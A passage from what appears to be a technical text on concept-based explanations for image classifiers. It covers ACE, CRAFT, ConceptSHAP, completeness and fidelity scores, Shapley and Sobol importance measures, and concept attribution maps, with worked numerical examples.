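Participants nearly always agreed about what ACE's concepts showed, but those concepts covered only about three of the five relevant shapes. The other methods sometimes returned the same shape twice, mixed two shapes or picked an irrelevant one. So a bank can be incomplete even when people easily recognise its concepts.

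The comparison favours the new method because its training used labels that depended on exactly the five shapes it had to find, while PCA and k-means had only the activations. The setting was also unusually convenient, since five concepts were enough and that number was known in advance.

The second test used Animals with Attributes, a set of photographs of 50 kinds of animal, and an Inception-v3 network with 90% accuracy. Yeh and colleagues learned 70 concepts, then removed one concept from any pair whose directions had a dot product above 0.95, which left 53. Many duplicates remained after training despite the penalty on similarity, perhaps because the penalty averages over all pairs. Among 70 concepts, one pair of identical directions raises the average by only 0.0004.

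The 53 concepts serve all the classes, whereas ACE and CRAFT build a separate bank for each class. One concept, whose nearest patches show grass, is important for the squirrel, rabbit and bobcat classes. Another concept's nearest patches show oval heads with large black eyes. The bank had a higher completeness score than those of the other methods, which is unsurprising because only this method trained for completeness. The same method scored much lower without the accuracy term, so coherent and distinct concepts don't automatically preserve the network's decisions.

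Yeh and colleagues did not run a user study for the animals. Their examples are also selective, because they show a class's top concepts only if the nearest patches are very similar to the concept's direction. The completeness score covers all 53 concepts, so some of it may come from concepts that nobody could name.

### Why a high score can mislead

The score measures accuracy on the correct labels, not agreement with the network. In the example above, the network was right for 90 photographs in 100 and the concept version for 80. The two could agree on as many as 90 photographs, if the concept version repeats the network's ten mistakes, or on as few as 70, and the score would be 0.89 either way. It could even exceed 1 if the map corrects some of the network's errors. Those errors are often the reason someone wants an explanation, as with the astronaut that a network classified as a shovel.

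Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, therefore replace the correct labels with the network's own predictions. In their example, a model decides on loans, and whether an applicant later repaid the loan is irrelevant to how the applicant's profession affects the model's decision. This change is easy to make and fixes the first problem.

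The map is harder to fix. Yeh and colleagues use the network's own head after the map so that the score reflects the network they want to explain. But the formula allows any map, including one that computes the class from the coefficients and then produces activations that the head will assign to that class. As long as the head can output every class, the head hardly restricts the result. In their 2022 chapter, Yeh and colleagues describe the numerator as the accuracy of the best possible classifier that uses only the concept scores.

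A real map is less powerful than that, but it is still large. With 500 hidden units and 2,048 activations, its second layer alone has about a million weights. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, argue that such a map defeats the purpose of the explanation, because no reader can follow a million weights from the concepts to the prediction. The map can also make up for a bad bank. In their tests, random concepts beat concepts taken from the network's own weights. They add that the score covers only the correct class, so it misses errors in the other classes' scores.

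A meaningless bank can be complete. If a bank has as many independent directions as there are activations, the dot products contain all the information in the activations, whatever the directions represent. The 2022 version of the score omits the threshold and the scaling, so any such bank would score at least 1. The score is more informative for small banks, although with ten concepts in 49 cells the map already receives 490 numbers.

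Completeness also doesn't show that the network uses the concepts. Feng and colleagues prove that, for one yes-or-no concept and a network with two possible answers, the best map from concept to answer picks the network's more common answer for each value of the concept. Suppose half of the photographs show dry grass, and the network outputs "zebra" for 90% of those and 10% of the rest. The grass concept then recovers 90% of the network's answers, even if those answers depend only on the zebras.

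Feng and colleagues distinguish the two older methods by associating completeness with sufficiency and TCAV with necessity. The first association fits if "sufficient" means sufficient to predict the network's output. Their proof for TCAV needs much stronger assumptions. It applies to the average sensitivity at the last layer instead of the usual count, and it assumes that the network predicts the class if and only if the activations point almost exactly along the class weights.

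Vielhaben and colleagues avoid both labels and a learned map. They split the head's weights for a class, $v_c$, into a part that the concepts can build and a remainder $v_c^\perp$ perpendicular to all of them. Their completeness score is

$$1 - \frac{\|v_c^\perp\|^2}{\|v_c\|^2}$$

If the class weights are (3, 4) and the only concept is (1, 0), the remainder is (0, 4) and the score is 1 − 16/25 = 0.36. Vielhaben and colleagues add concepts until the score reaches 0.5. A flexible map can't raise this version of the score, but the score requires a linear head. It also doesn't account for how much the activations vary, so a large weight on an activation that is nearly always zero counts in full.

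### From reconstruction error to completeness

Kůr and colleagues ask how well the concepts recover the network's outputs, whether or not those outputs are correct. They treat a discovery method as an encoder, which turns activations $a$ into coefficients $u$, and a decoder $D$, which turns the coefficients back into activations. In CRAFT, the encoder is non-negative least squares and the decoder is multiplication by the concept bank $W$, so $D(u) = uW$.

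A concept bank can be evaluated with three errors, each a root mean square over a set of images. The reconstruction error compares the activations rebuilt from the concept coefficients $u$, written $D(u)$, with the real ones. The fidelity error compares the head's output for the rebuilt activations, $h(D(u))$, with the network's output $f(x)$. The completeness error is the smallest error any function of the coefficients could achieve in predicting $f(x)$. *ConSim* (2025) similarly lists errors in the activations, errors in the logits and the original completeness score as separate measures of faithfulness.

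The three errors form a chain:

$$\text{completeness error} \le \text{fidelity error} \le L \times \text{reconstruction error}$$

The first inequality holds because decoding the coefficients and applying the head is one of the functions allowed on the left, so the best function can't do worse. The second uses the head's Lipschitz constant $L$, the largest factor by which the head can magnify a difference between two sets of activations:

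$$\|h(a) - h(a')\| \le L\, \|a - a'\|$$

For a single logit and a linear head, $L$ is the length of the class weight vector. In the earlier example with weights of 0.1 and 10, $L$ is about 10. An error of 0.2 therefore gives a bound of about 2, whichever activation is off, because the bound has to hold for an error in the worst direction.

This chain gives a reason to minimise reconstruction error, as NMF and PCA do, even if the goal is to preserve predictions. It also shows that this strategy is risky when $L$ is large, because a small error in an intermediate layer can then become a large one by the output, as Yeh and colleagues had warned. For a head with many layers, one can multiply the constants of the individual layers to bound $L$, but the result may be far too pessimistic.

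Kůr and colleagues measured the errors on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. In each of three runs, they took 25,000 photographs, learned the concepts from half and tested them on the other half. They compared PCA, NMF, k-means, a sparse autoencoder and an autoencoder with a nonlinear decoder, each with 5, 25 or 50 concepts shared across all 1,000 classes.

Just before the final layer, the fidelity error was 25–27% of the bound. After the last residual stage, where the activations still have 49 cells, it was 9–11%. The method and the number of concepts made little difference. Most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that hardly affect the output, and after the last residual stage, the errors in different cells also partly cancelled when the head averaged them. The bound holds, but it is too loose to estimate the actual error, which is easy to measure directly.

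They also tried more flexible functions of the coefficients, but the best they could train reduced the fidelity error by at most about 9%. For banks like these, it therefore seems reasonable to drop the learned map and report the fidelity error. The gain might be larger for accuracy, which depends only on which logit is highest.

The completeness error has the same weakness as the older score, because it allows any function. On a finite set of photographs, a single random direction will usually give every photograph a different coefficient. A function that maps each coefficient to the output for its photograph would then recover every output perfectly. Kůr and colleagues avoid this by testing on held-out photographs, but they can only estimate an upper limit for the completeness error.

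### Contributions that add up

People often want to know how much each concept contributed to a logit, and whether the contributions add up to the whole. Kůr and colleagues show that they add up exactly to the logit of the rebuilt activations if the decoder and the head are both affine, meaning that they only take weighted sums and add constants. For a decoder that multiplies by the bank,

$$h_c(uW) = b_c + \sum_k u_k\, (v_c \cdot w_k)$$

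so concept $k$ contributes $u_k (v_c \cdot w_k)$. The encoder can be nonlinear, so the result covers ACE, CRAFT and standard sparse autoencoders as well as ICE, provided the head is affine. It doesn't apply to TCAV, which has no decoder.

The earlier directions were (2, 0, 1) for a saw blade and (0, 1, 1) for an engine. If the class weights for "chain saw" are (1, 0.5, 1) and $b_c = 0$, one unit of blade contributes 3 to the logit and one unit of engine contributes 1.5. The crop with activations (2, 1, 2) contains one unit of each, so the contributions add up to 4.5, which is the network's actual logit. CRAFT describes the activations (3, 0, 1) as 1.4 units of blade, which contribute 4.2, but the network's logit is 4. The 4.2 is the exact logit for the rebuilt activations (2.8, 0, 1.4), which differ slightly from the real ones.

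The rebuilt logit can differ greatly from the network's own. In the ResNet-50 experiment, the contributions from the four methods with affine decoders summed to the rebuilt logit to within 0.00002, but the rebuilt logit for the predicted class typically differed from the network's own by about 6. An increase of 6 in one logit multiplies the odds of that class by about 400. A bank of 50 concepts is very small for 1,000 classes, so a separate bank for each class may do much better. Still, the example shows why the fidelity error should be reported even when the contributions add up to the rebuilt logit.

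If the head or the decoder isn't affine, the contribution of a concept depends on how it is calculated. Suppose a network responds only when a blade and an engine appear together, so its output is the product of their coefficients, $u_1 u_2$. If both coefficients are 1, the output is 1. Adding either concept alone to an empty image gives 0, so the contributions add up to 0. Removing either concept from the full image lowers the output by 1, so the contributions add up to 2. Multiplying each coefficient by its gradient also gives a total of 2. With an affine decoder and head, all three calculations give the same contributions.

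Kůr and colleagues give a second bound on this discrepancy. The bound grows with the curvature of the output and the size of the coefficients. It was of little practical use in their experiment because, for the nonlinear decoder, it was several hundred times the actual error. The choice of calculation mattered more. With 50 concepts, the result of multiplying by the gradient differed from the rebuilt logit by about 0.1, while the result of adding or removing concepts differed by 2.4 to 4.5. Even a linear head gives exact sums only for logits, because softmax, which converts them into probabilities, is not affine.

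### Complete banks that mean nothing

None of these guarantees depends on whether a concept means anything to a person. If every activation counts as a concept, the reconstruction error is zero, so the fidelity and completeness errors are zero too. With a linear head, the contributions also add up exactly. The explanation would then be the same list of 2,048 unnamed numbers it was supposed to replace. Kůr and colleagues state that the meaning of concepts needs a separate evaluation.

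The guarantees also can't be used to choose between two banks that fit equally well, such as the pure blade and engine and the earlier mixtures of them, (4, 1, 3) and (2, 2, 3). With the pure bank, the crop (6, 3, 6) contains three units of each concept, and the contributions are 9 for the blade and 4.5 for the engine. With the mixed bank, it contains one unit of each mixture, and the contributions are 7.5 and 6. Both banks rebuild the crop exactly, and their contributions add up to the correct logit of 13.5. A reader would conclude from the pure bank that the blade matters twice as much as the engine, but would see in the mixed bank two concepts of similar importance, each showing some blade and some engine.

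## Scoring how much each concept matters

A concept can help to rebuild a network's activations without affecting its decision. In their 2023 comparison of discovery methods, Fel and colleagues give the example of grass in a photograph of a St Bernard. Grass may account for much of the activations, but the network may not need it to recognise the dog. Each concept in the bank therefore needs a separate importance score.

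The TCAV, ConceptSHAP and CRAFT scores measure different things. TCAV counts how often a small step along a concept's direction raises the logit. ConceptSHAP gives each concept a share of the accuracy that the network keeps when it predicts from the concept coefficients alone. CRAFT's total Sobol index measures how much the output varies when the coefficients are randomly scaled down.

### Dividing a payoff among players

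ConceptSHAP applies a rule from game theory, devised by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, for fairly dividing a payoff that several players earn together. A player's contribution depends on who else is already playing, so Shapley lets the players join one at a time, records how much the payoff rises as each one joins, and averages each player's increases over every possible order.

In ConceptSHAP, the players are the concepts and the payoff is the completeness score $\eta$. Suppose the score is 0.5 for concept 1 alone, 0.3 for concept 2 alone and 0.9 for both. The concepts can be added in either order.

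| Order | Concept 1 adds | Concept 2 adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2, then 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.35 |

The shares of 0.55 and 0.35 add up to the full 0.9, but the scores from simpler rules don't. Scoring each concept on its own gives 0.5 and 0.3, which leaves 0.1 unassigned. Scoring each by the loss when it is missing gives 0.6 and 0.4, which exceeds the total by 0.1.

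For a bank of $K$ concepts, Yeh and colleagues define the ConceptSHAP value of concept $k$ as

$$s_k = \sum_{S \subseteq W \setminus \{w_k\}} \frac{|S|!\,(K - |S| - 1)!}{K!}\,\big[\eta(S \cup \{w_k\}) - \eta(S)\big]$$

The sum runs over every set $S$ of other concepts, including the empty set. The bracket is the amount concept $k$ adds to $S$, and the fraction is the share of all orderings of the concepts in which exactly those in $S$ come before $k$. With three concepts, the fraction is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each set of one concept, and 1/3 for the set of two.

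Shapley's rule is the only one that satisfies four axioms. Efficiency means the values add up to the completeness score of the whole bank. Symmetry means two concepts have equal values if they add the same amount to every set of the other concepts. The dummy axiom gives a value of zero to a concept that never adds anything. Additivity means that if the payoff is a weighted sum of two scores, each concept's value is the same weighted sum of its values for those scores.

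The axioms make the division fair, but they don't ensure that the payoff is a good measure of what the network uses. In the earlier example, dry grass recovered 90% of a network's "zebra" answers, so ConceptSHAP would give it a high value even though the network ignored it.

### Values for a single class

A concept can be essential for one class and useless for the rest. If it adds 0.5 to the accuracy on one of 50 equally common classes and nothing elsewhere, it adds only 0.01 overall. Yeh and colleagues therefore also define a completeness score for each class $c$:

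$$\eta_c(W) = \frac{P_c\big[\arg\max_{c'} h_{c'}(\hat\psi(u)) = c\big] - r_c}{P\big[\arg\max_{c'} f_{c'}(x) = y\big] - r}$$

$P_c$ is the probability among images with label $c$, $r_c$ is the accuracy of random guessing on them, and $\hat\psi$ is the map from coefficients to activations that worked best for all classes together. Putting $\eta_c$ into the Shapley formula gives the per-class ConceptSHAP values.

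The denominator still covers every class, so the overall completeness score is the average of the class scores, weighted by the number of images in each class. By additivity, the same holds for each concept's values. The shared denominator also allows a class score to exceed 1. Suppose a network is right for 90% of all photographs, random guessing is right for 2%, and the concepts alone are enough to recognise 98% of the zebras. The score for zebras is 0.96 / 0.88, or about 1.09.

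A concept can have a high per-class value even when it is evidence against the class. For example, "stripes" may have a high value for "horse" even though stripes lower the "horse" logit, because knowing that an animal has no stripes helps to identify a horse.

### A share of accuracy and an effect on the output

Yeh and colleagues also applied ConceptSHAP to a network that labels film reviews as positive or negative. They found a set of four concepts with a completeness score of 0.97. As a check, they took one concept at a time and added five phrases typical of it to the end of every test review. Before any additions, the network's average prediction was 0.516, where 1 is the most positive.

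| Concept | ConceptSHAP | Average prediction after adding phrases |
|---|---|---|
| 1: direct criticism of the film | 0.280 | 0.103 |
| 2: other negative remarks | 0.306 | 0.364 |
| 3: mostly positive comments on the plot | 0.174 | 0.594 |
| 4: strong praise | 0.141 | 0.678 |

The phrases moved the predictions in the expected directions. But concept 1 had a much larger effect than concept 2 despite its lower ConceptSHAP value, as did concept 4 compared with concept 3. Yeh and colleagues suggest that concept 2 helps with mildly negative reviews that concept 1 doesn't account for. This is plausible because a concept's ConceptSHAP value depends on the cases it decides, regardless of how much it changes the output in each one.

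The four values add up to 0.90, but the efficiency property requires a total of 0.97. Yeh and colleagues estimated the values by regression, which may explain the difference. Four concepts form only 16 possible sets, so they could have calculated the values exactly.

### The same rule for pixels

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, applies Shapley's rule to feature attribution. The players are the pixels or regions of one image, and the payoff is the network's output when only some of them are present. A SHAP value of 2 for a region means adding the region raises the logit by 2 on average, across the orders in which the regions can be added. A ConceptSHAP value of 0.2 means the concept contributes 0.2 to a completeness score measured over a whole dataset.

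The two methods also differ in how they remove a player. SHAP has to fill the missing pixels with something, such as grey, which may produce an unusual image. ConceptSHAP drops the missing concept's coefficients and looks for the best map from the remaining ones, so removing a concept reduces accuracy only slightly if the others contain the same information. More information can't make the best map less accurate, so a concept's overall value should never be negative, apart from errors in training, whereas SHAP values are negative for regions that lower the output.

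One can also apply Shapley's rule with concepts as the players and the logit as the payoff. In the earlier network whose output is $u_1 u_2$, with both coefficients at 1, the blade and the engine each contribute 0 when added first and 1 when added second. Shapley's rule averages over the two orders, so each concept gets ½, and the two values sum to the output.

### Random masks and the total Sobol index

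In the CRAFT paper, Fel and colleagues object to TCAV's use of derivatives because the gradients of large networks are noisy. They argue that the noise gets worse the farther the chosen layer is from the output. CRAFT makes large random changes to the concept coefficients instead.

For an input with coefficients $u$, CRAFT draws a number $m_k$ between 0 and 1 for each concept, with all values equally likely. It multiplies each coefficient by its number, rebuilds the activations and runs the head:

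$$Y = h_c\big((u \odot m)\,W\big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. A mask value of 0 removes the concept and a value of 1 leaves it unchanged. After many draws, CRAFT calculates the total Sobol index of each concept:

$$S_k^T = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{m_{\sim k}}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{m_k}(Y \mid m_{\sim k})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

Here $m_{\sim k}$ stands for the masks of all the other concepts. The numerator is the variance of the output as $m_k$ changes and the other masks stay fixed, averaged over many settings of those other masks. The denominator is the variance of the output when all the masks change together.

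Suppose that $Y = 3m_1 + m_2$. A number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, so the first term contributes 9/12 to the variance and the second contributes 1/12. The indices are

$$S_1^T = \frac{9/12}{10/12} = 0.9, \qquad S_2^T = \frac{1/12}{10/12} = 0.1$$

The first concept contributes three times as much to the output as the second, but its index is nine times as large, because variance depends on the square. For a linear head, let $c_k = u_k (v_c \cdot w_k)$ be the contribution of concept $k$ to the logit. The index is then

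$$S_k^T = \frac{c_k^2}{\sum_j c_j^2}$$

In the earlier crop of a chain saw, the blade contributed 3 to the logit and the engine 1.5, so their indices are 0.8 and 0.2. These indices are not shares of the logit, since the blade's index is four times the engine's but its contribution is only twice as large.

Squaring also removes the sign. If $Y = 3m_1 - m_2$, the second concept lowers the output, but the indices are still 0.9 and 0.1. A concept near the top of CRAFT's ranking for "chain saw" might therefore be evidence against a chain saw. Reporting the sign of $c_k$ next to the index would show the direction of the concept's effect, at least for a linear head.

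### What the total index adds

The index came to CRAFT from feature attribution. Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, applied random masks to regions of an image rather than to concepts. They compare the total index with the first-order index, which measures the share of variance due to one region by itself:

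$$S_k = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid m_k]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

A region's total index is never smaller than its first-order index, and the gap between them measures how much of the region's influence depends on other regions. In one cat photograph, the tufts on the ear tips affect the network's output, but only in combination with an eye. Occluding one region at a time can miss this dependence.

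In the blade-and-engine network, with both coefficients at 1 and an output of $m_1 m_2$, each concept has a first-order index of 3/7, and the remaining 1/7 of the variance comes from their interaction. The total index counts the interaction for both concepts, so each has a total index of 4/7, and the two total indices add up to 8/7. In general, total Sobol indices add up to 1 if the concepts don't interact and to more than 1 if they do, so they aren't shares of a whole as ConceptSHAP values are.

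### Exclusive or

Yeh and colleagues use exclusive or (XOR) to argue that a score based on derivatives can miss important concepts. XOR is true when exactly one of two things is present. Suppose each of two concepts has a coefficient of 0 or 1, all four combinations are equally common, and the output for a class is

$$y = u_1 + u_2 - 2u_1 u_2$$

The output is 1 for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), which belong to the class, and 0 for (0, 0) and (1, 1), which do not. Both concepts are necessary, because knowing only one of them leaves the two outputs equally likely.

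The derivative with respect to $u_1$ is $1 - 2u_2$. It equals 1 at (1, 0) and −1 at (0, 1), so increasing $u_1$ raises the logit for one of the class's two kinds of input and lowers it for the other. The TCAV score is 0.5, and by symmetry it is 0.5 for the second concept too. The significance test treats 0.5 as no consistent effect, so a TCAV user would discard both concepts. Both have strong effects on individual inputs, but these effects have opposite signs and cancel in the count.

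In ConceptSHAP, either concept alone has a completeness score of 0, and the two together have a score of 1. Whichever concept is added second therefore contributes the whole 1, and averaging over both orders gives each concept a value of 0.5. This equals the TCAV score but has the opposite meaning, because here each concept accounts for half of what there is to explain.

The total Sobol index depends on which input the masks change. At (1, 1), the output with masks is

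$$Y = m_1 + m_2 - 2m_1 m_2 = \tfrac{1}{2} - 2\big(m_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)\big(m_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

The average of $Y$ is ½ for every value of $m_1$, so the first-order indices are zero. All of the variance comes from the interaction, and each concept has a total index of 1.

However, CRAFT analyses only inputs that the network assigns to the class, which excludes (1, 1). At (1, 0), the second coefficient stays at 0 whatever its mask is, so $Y = m_1$ and the indices are 1 and 0. At (0, 1) they are 0 and 1. Each concept's index averages 0.5 over the class, and the indices show no interaction. Masks can only reduce a concept that is present, so they can't show that the network depends on a concept being absent.

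### Concepts that occur together

Discovery methods often return the same concept more than once. Suppose one concept adds 0.3 to the completeness score and another adds 0.5, whatever else is in the bank. If the bank contains two copies of the second concept, either copy is enough to add the 0.5, so ConceptSHAP gives each 0.25 and the first concept ranks highest. Yeh and colleagues reduced this problem by removing near-duplicates from their animal bank before calculating the values, but they compared only the concepts' directions. Two concepts with very different directions, such as a snout and a pair of ears, can still appear in the same photographs, and they will share credit in the same way.

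Duplicates distort Sobol indices even more. Two concepts that contribute 4 and 3 to a logit have indices of 0.64 and 0.36. If the first is split into two copies that contribute 2 each, the indices become 0.24, 0.24 and 0.53, so the copies' combined index is lower than the other concept's. TCAV scores don't change when a copy is added to the concept bank, because the derivative along a direction doesn't depend on the rest of the bank.

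CRAFT draws its masks independently of one another, so the indices remain mathematically valid even if the concepts are correlated in photographs. However, many of the masked activations may not correspond to any real image. For example, one might represent a chain saw with a full blade and hardly any engine. The head's response to such activations may be a poor guide to its response to photographs, which is also a concern when occlusion covers parts of an image with grey squares.

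### The cost of each score

TCAV takes little compute when the concept bank already exists. It needs only one gradient of the head per image, and the dot product of that gradient with each concept direction gives the sensitivity to that concept. For a concept chosen by the user, most of the computation goes into retraining the CAV against different random images.

ConceptSHAP requires the most computation to calculate exactly, because a bank of $K$ concepts has $2^K$ subsets. Ten concepts have 1,024 subsets, and the 53 animal concepts have about nine quadrillion. Taken literally, the definition also requires training a new map for each subset. Yeh and colleagues estimate the values with KernelSHAP, which scores a sample of subsets and fits a weighted linear regression to the scores.

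For the Sobol index, CRAFT uses an estimator named after Jansen. It draws $N$ sets of masks, redraws only the mask for concept $k$ in each set, and compares the outputs before and after:

$$S_k^T \approx \frac{1}{2N\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \big(Y_n - Y_n^{(k)}\big)^2$$

The formula includes a factor of 2 because the squared difference between two independent draws is, on average, twice the variance. CRAFT also spreads the masks more evenly than random numbers would, so it needs fewer of them. With 32 sets of masks and 25 concepts, this takes about 850 runs of the head per input, which is fast if the head is a single linear layer but slow if it contains most of the network.

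### The best rules at the last layer

In the 2023 comparison, Fel and colleagues treat importance scoring as feature attribution with concept coefficients in place of pixels, so they can reuse almost any heatmap method. They show how several of these methods simplify at the last layer, where the head is linear. The table expresses the results in terms of the contribution $c_k$, and its last row follows from the calculation above.

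| Rule | Score of concept $k$ |
|---|---|
| Gradient | $v_c \cdot w_k$ |
| SmoothGrad (average gradient under small random changes) | $v_c \cdot w_k$ |
| VarGrad (variance of those gradients) | 0 |
| Gradient times coefficient | $c_k$ |
| Integrated Gradients from a baseline of zero | $c_k$ |
| Occlusion | $c_k$ |
| RISE (average output under random masks that leave concept $k$ intact) | a constant plus $c_k/2$ |
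| Total Sobol index | $c_k^2 / \sum_j c_j^2$ |

Fel and colleagues prove that gradient times coefficient, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE are optimal at this layer on three tests of faithfulness. Two tests remove or restore concepts in order of importance and track the logit. The third removes random groups of concepts and correlates their summed scores with the drop in the logit. The proof uses matroid theory. These methods are optimal because, with a linear head, removing concept $k$ lowers the logit by exactly $c_k$, whichever other concepts are missing, so removing the concepts with the largest $c_k$ first lowers it as fast as possible.

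The plain gradient isn't on the list because it ignores how much of a concept is present. If a crop contains one unit of blade and four of engine, with gradients of 3 and 1.5, their contributions are 3 and 6. The gradient ranks the blade first even though the engine contributes more. The Sobol index isn't on the list either, because it squares the contributions and so ignores their sign. With contributions of 3, −2 and 1, it ranks the harmful concept second, and removing that concept early raises the logit. When no contribution is negative, the Sobol index gives the optimal order, but squaring still distorts the correlation in the third test.

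This result is about scoring a given bank on a given input, so even a bank of meaningless directions has optimal scores. The theorems don't apply to earlier layers. When Fel and colleagues tested eight scoring rules at different depths of a ResNet-50, the scores were generally more faithful closer to the output. They then used Integrated Gradients at the last layer for the rest of the paper, although several of them had used Sobol indices for CRAFT.

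The evidence for CRAFT's use of Sobol indices compares them only with TCAV. Fel and colleagues removed concepts in order of importance for 100,000 images, and the logit fell faster with the Sobol ranking than with the TCAV ranking. The result also held for concept banks from PCA and two other methods. Bhusal and colleagues cite it as their reason for using Sobol indices in FACE. But TCAV is a weak baseline at the last layer, where its count is 0 or 1 for each direction and can't rank the many concepts that score 1. The comparison therefore supports replacing the count, but doesn't show that variance is better than the contribution $c_k$, which takes one multiplication to compute.

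### From single images to a class

Fel and colleagues summarize a class differently, using scores for individual images. They call a concept prevalent if it is often the most important one in an image, and reliable if the network is usually right about the images where it is most important.

For "lemon", the texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90% of the images. When a pile of round, yellow objects was the most important, the network was right only 40% of the time. The scores also suggest reasons for some mistakes. For example, the network may have classified an orange as a lemon because of its peel, and a cathedral roof as a lemon because of its wedge shape. A single class-wide score would show that peel matters for lemons, but not that the network tends to fail on piles of fruit.

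### Contributions built into the network

All of these scores describe a network that was trained without a concept bank. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, put the bank inside the network instead. A sparse autoencoder in an intermediate layer turns the activations into concept coefficients, and the later layers receive only the activations rebuilt from them. Those layers have no constant terms, and each multiplies its input by weights that depend on that input. The logit is therefore an exact sum over concepts $k$ and positions $(i, j)$:

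$$f_c(x) = \sum_k \sum_{i,j} \tilde v_{c,ijk}(u)\, u_{ijk}$$

The inner sum is the contribution of concept $k$, and $\tilde v_{c,ijk}(u)$ is the combined weight of the later layers. In one example, a concept for the colour yellow in an early layer contributes 4.3% of the "school bus" logit. This calculation works at any layer where the network has such a bank. For ordinary classifiers, the exact sums required a linear head.

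Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found that removing concepts in order of these contributions lowered the logit more effectively than ordering them by gradient or Sobol index. Because their banks contain 8,192 to 16,384 concepts, they could use only four sets of masks for the Sobol index, which still took over 32,000 runs per image. Estimates from so few sets are rough, so the result is stronger evidence that Sobol indices require heavy computation in large banks than that they are inaccurate.

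Although the contributions sum exactly to the output, a concept's contribution doesn't measure how much the output would change without it. The weights depend on the input, so removing one concept changes the weights of the others. For example, a single such layer with weights (0.6, 0.8) multiplies the usual weighted sum by the cosine between the weights and the input. For the input (1, 1), the contributions are 0.59 and 0.79, and the output is 1.39. Removing the second input reduces the output to 0.36, a drop of 1.03 instead of 0.79. Measuring the effect of removing a concept therefore still requires running the network again.

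## Locating a concept in the image

Feature attribution can explain any single number that a network computes from an image. Most heatmaps explain a class logit, but the same methods can explain a concept coefficient. The resulting concept attribution map shows which pixels led the network to detect the concept.

Locating a CAV's concept is fairly easy, because the coefficient can be the dot product $w_k \cdot g(x)$, which has a gradient just as a logit does. *Explaining AI-based Decision Support Systems using Concept Localization Maps* (Lucieri, Bajwa and colleagues, 2020) extended CAVs to mark the regions where a concept appears. Lucieri and colleagues tested the maps on synthetic images with ten annotated concepts. The maps found above 80% of the true regions (recall) for the most relevant concepts and above 60% on average. Fel and colleagues overlook this work when they call CRAFT the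 first concept-based method with attribution maps, but they had a harder problem to solve.

### A coefficient without a formula

CRAFT's search for the best non-negative coefficients returns numbers, but no formula that one could differentiate.

The pseudo-inverse, a standard formula for least squares, is a shortcut that can give wrong coefficients here because it ignores the ban on negative ones. With the earlier directions for a saw blade, (2, 0, 1), and an engine, (0, 1, 1), it gives an engine coefficient of −0.22 instead of 0 for the activations (3, 0, 1). Its derivative is also wrong. The pseudo-inverse's engine coefficient changes by (−0.22, 0.56, 0.44) per unit of each activation, so one could draw a detailed map of an engine that CRAFT did not find.

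With a single concept, the constrained problem does have a formula:

$$u = \max\left(0,\ \frac{a \cdot w}{w \cdot w}\right)$$

It has a different derivative in each of two cases:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial a} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{w}{w \cdot w} & \text{if } a \cdot w > 0 \\[2mm] 0 & \text{if } a \cdot w < 0 \end{cases}$$

For the blade, $w \cdot w = 5$. The activations (2, 1, 2) give $u = 6/5 = 1.2$ and a derivative of (0.4, 0, 0.2), so raising the first activation by 0.1 raises the coefficient by 0.04. In a layer that allows negative activations, (−1, 0, 1) would give $a \cdot w = -1$. The coefficient is then 0 and stays 0 after any small enough change, so the derivative is also 0. When $a \cdot w$ is exactly 0, the function has a kink, so it has no derivative there.

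CRAFT's activations and directions have no negative entries, so a lone concept never reaches the second case. With several overlapping concepts, zeros are common.

### Differentiating the solution

Even without a formula, we know what the best coefficients must look like. Let $\mu_k$ be the slope of the error $\tfrac{1}{2}\|a - uW\|^2$ as $u_k$ increases. At the solution,

$$(uW - a) \cdot w_k = \mu_k, \qquad u_k \ge 0, \qquad \mu_k \ge 0, \qquad u_k\, \mu_k = 0$$

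These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions. The last one requires at least one of $u_k$ and $\mu_k$ to be zero. If a concept is present, its slope must be zero, since otherwise a slightly different coefficient would fit better. An absent concept may have a positive slope, which means that adding it would make the fit worse. For (3, 0, 1), the solution is 1.4 units of blade and none of engine, with slopes of 0 and 0.4.

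Now suppose the activations change very slightly. The coefficients must change so that the conditions still hold, and this requirement determines their derivative. An absent concept with a positive slope stays absent, so its derivative is zero. For the concepts that are present, the slopes must stay at zero, which gives one linear equation per concept. In the crop with activations (2, 1, 2), both concepts are present, and the equations are

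$$5\,\delta u_1 + \delta u_2 = w_1 \cdot \delta a, \qquad \delta u_1 + 2\,\delta u_2 = w_2 \cdot \delta a$$

Here $\delta$ is a small change, and the numbers on the left are dot products between the directions. Solving for the blade gives the derivative $(4, -1, 1)/9$. For (3, 0, 1), the engine is absent and only the equation $5\,\delta u_1 = w_1 \cdot \delta a$ remains, so the blade's derivative is (0.4, 0, 0.2), as in the one-concept case.

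The implicit function theorem is the general version of this argument. If $s$ contains all the coefficients and slopes, and $F(s, a) = 0$ collects the equations they must satisfy, then

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial a} = -\left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial s}\right)^{-1} \frac{\partial F}{\partial a}$$

as long as the inverse exists, which fails at kinks. The theorem needs only the finished solution, so the software doesn't have to differentiate every step of the search. It does need the slopes $\mu_k$, which the NMF routine in the popular library scikit-learn doesn't return. Fel and colleagues therefore wrote their own solver. They also avoid computing the inverse, which would take too much computation, and solve the linear equations directly.

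### From activations to pixels

The chain rule combines this derivative with the network's ordinary gradients:

$$\frac{\partial u_k}{\partial x_{ij,r}} = \sum_m \frac{\partial u_k}{\partial a_m}\, \frac{\partial a_m}{\partial x_{ij,r}}$$

The first factor measures how the coefficient changes with activation $m$, and the second measures how that activation changes with one of a pixel's colour values. The software computes the list $d_k = \partial u_k / \partial a$, holds it fixed, and runs one backward pass for the number $d_k \cdot g(x)$. Any gradient-based heatmap method can use the result. Fel and colleagues used Grad-CAM for their maps of the chain saw.

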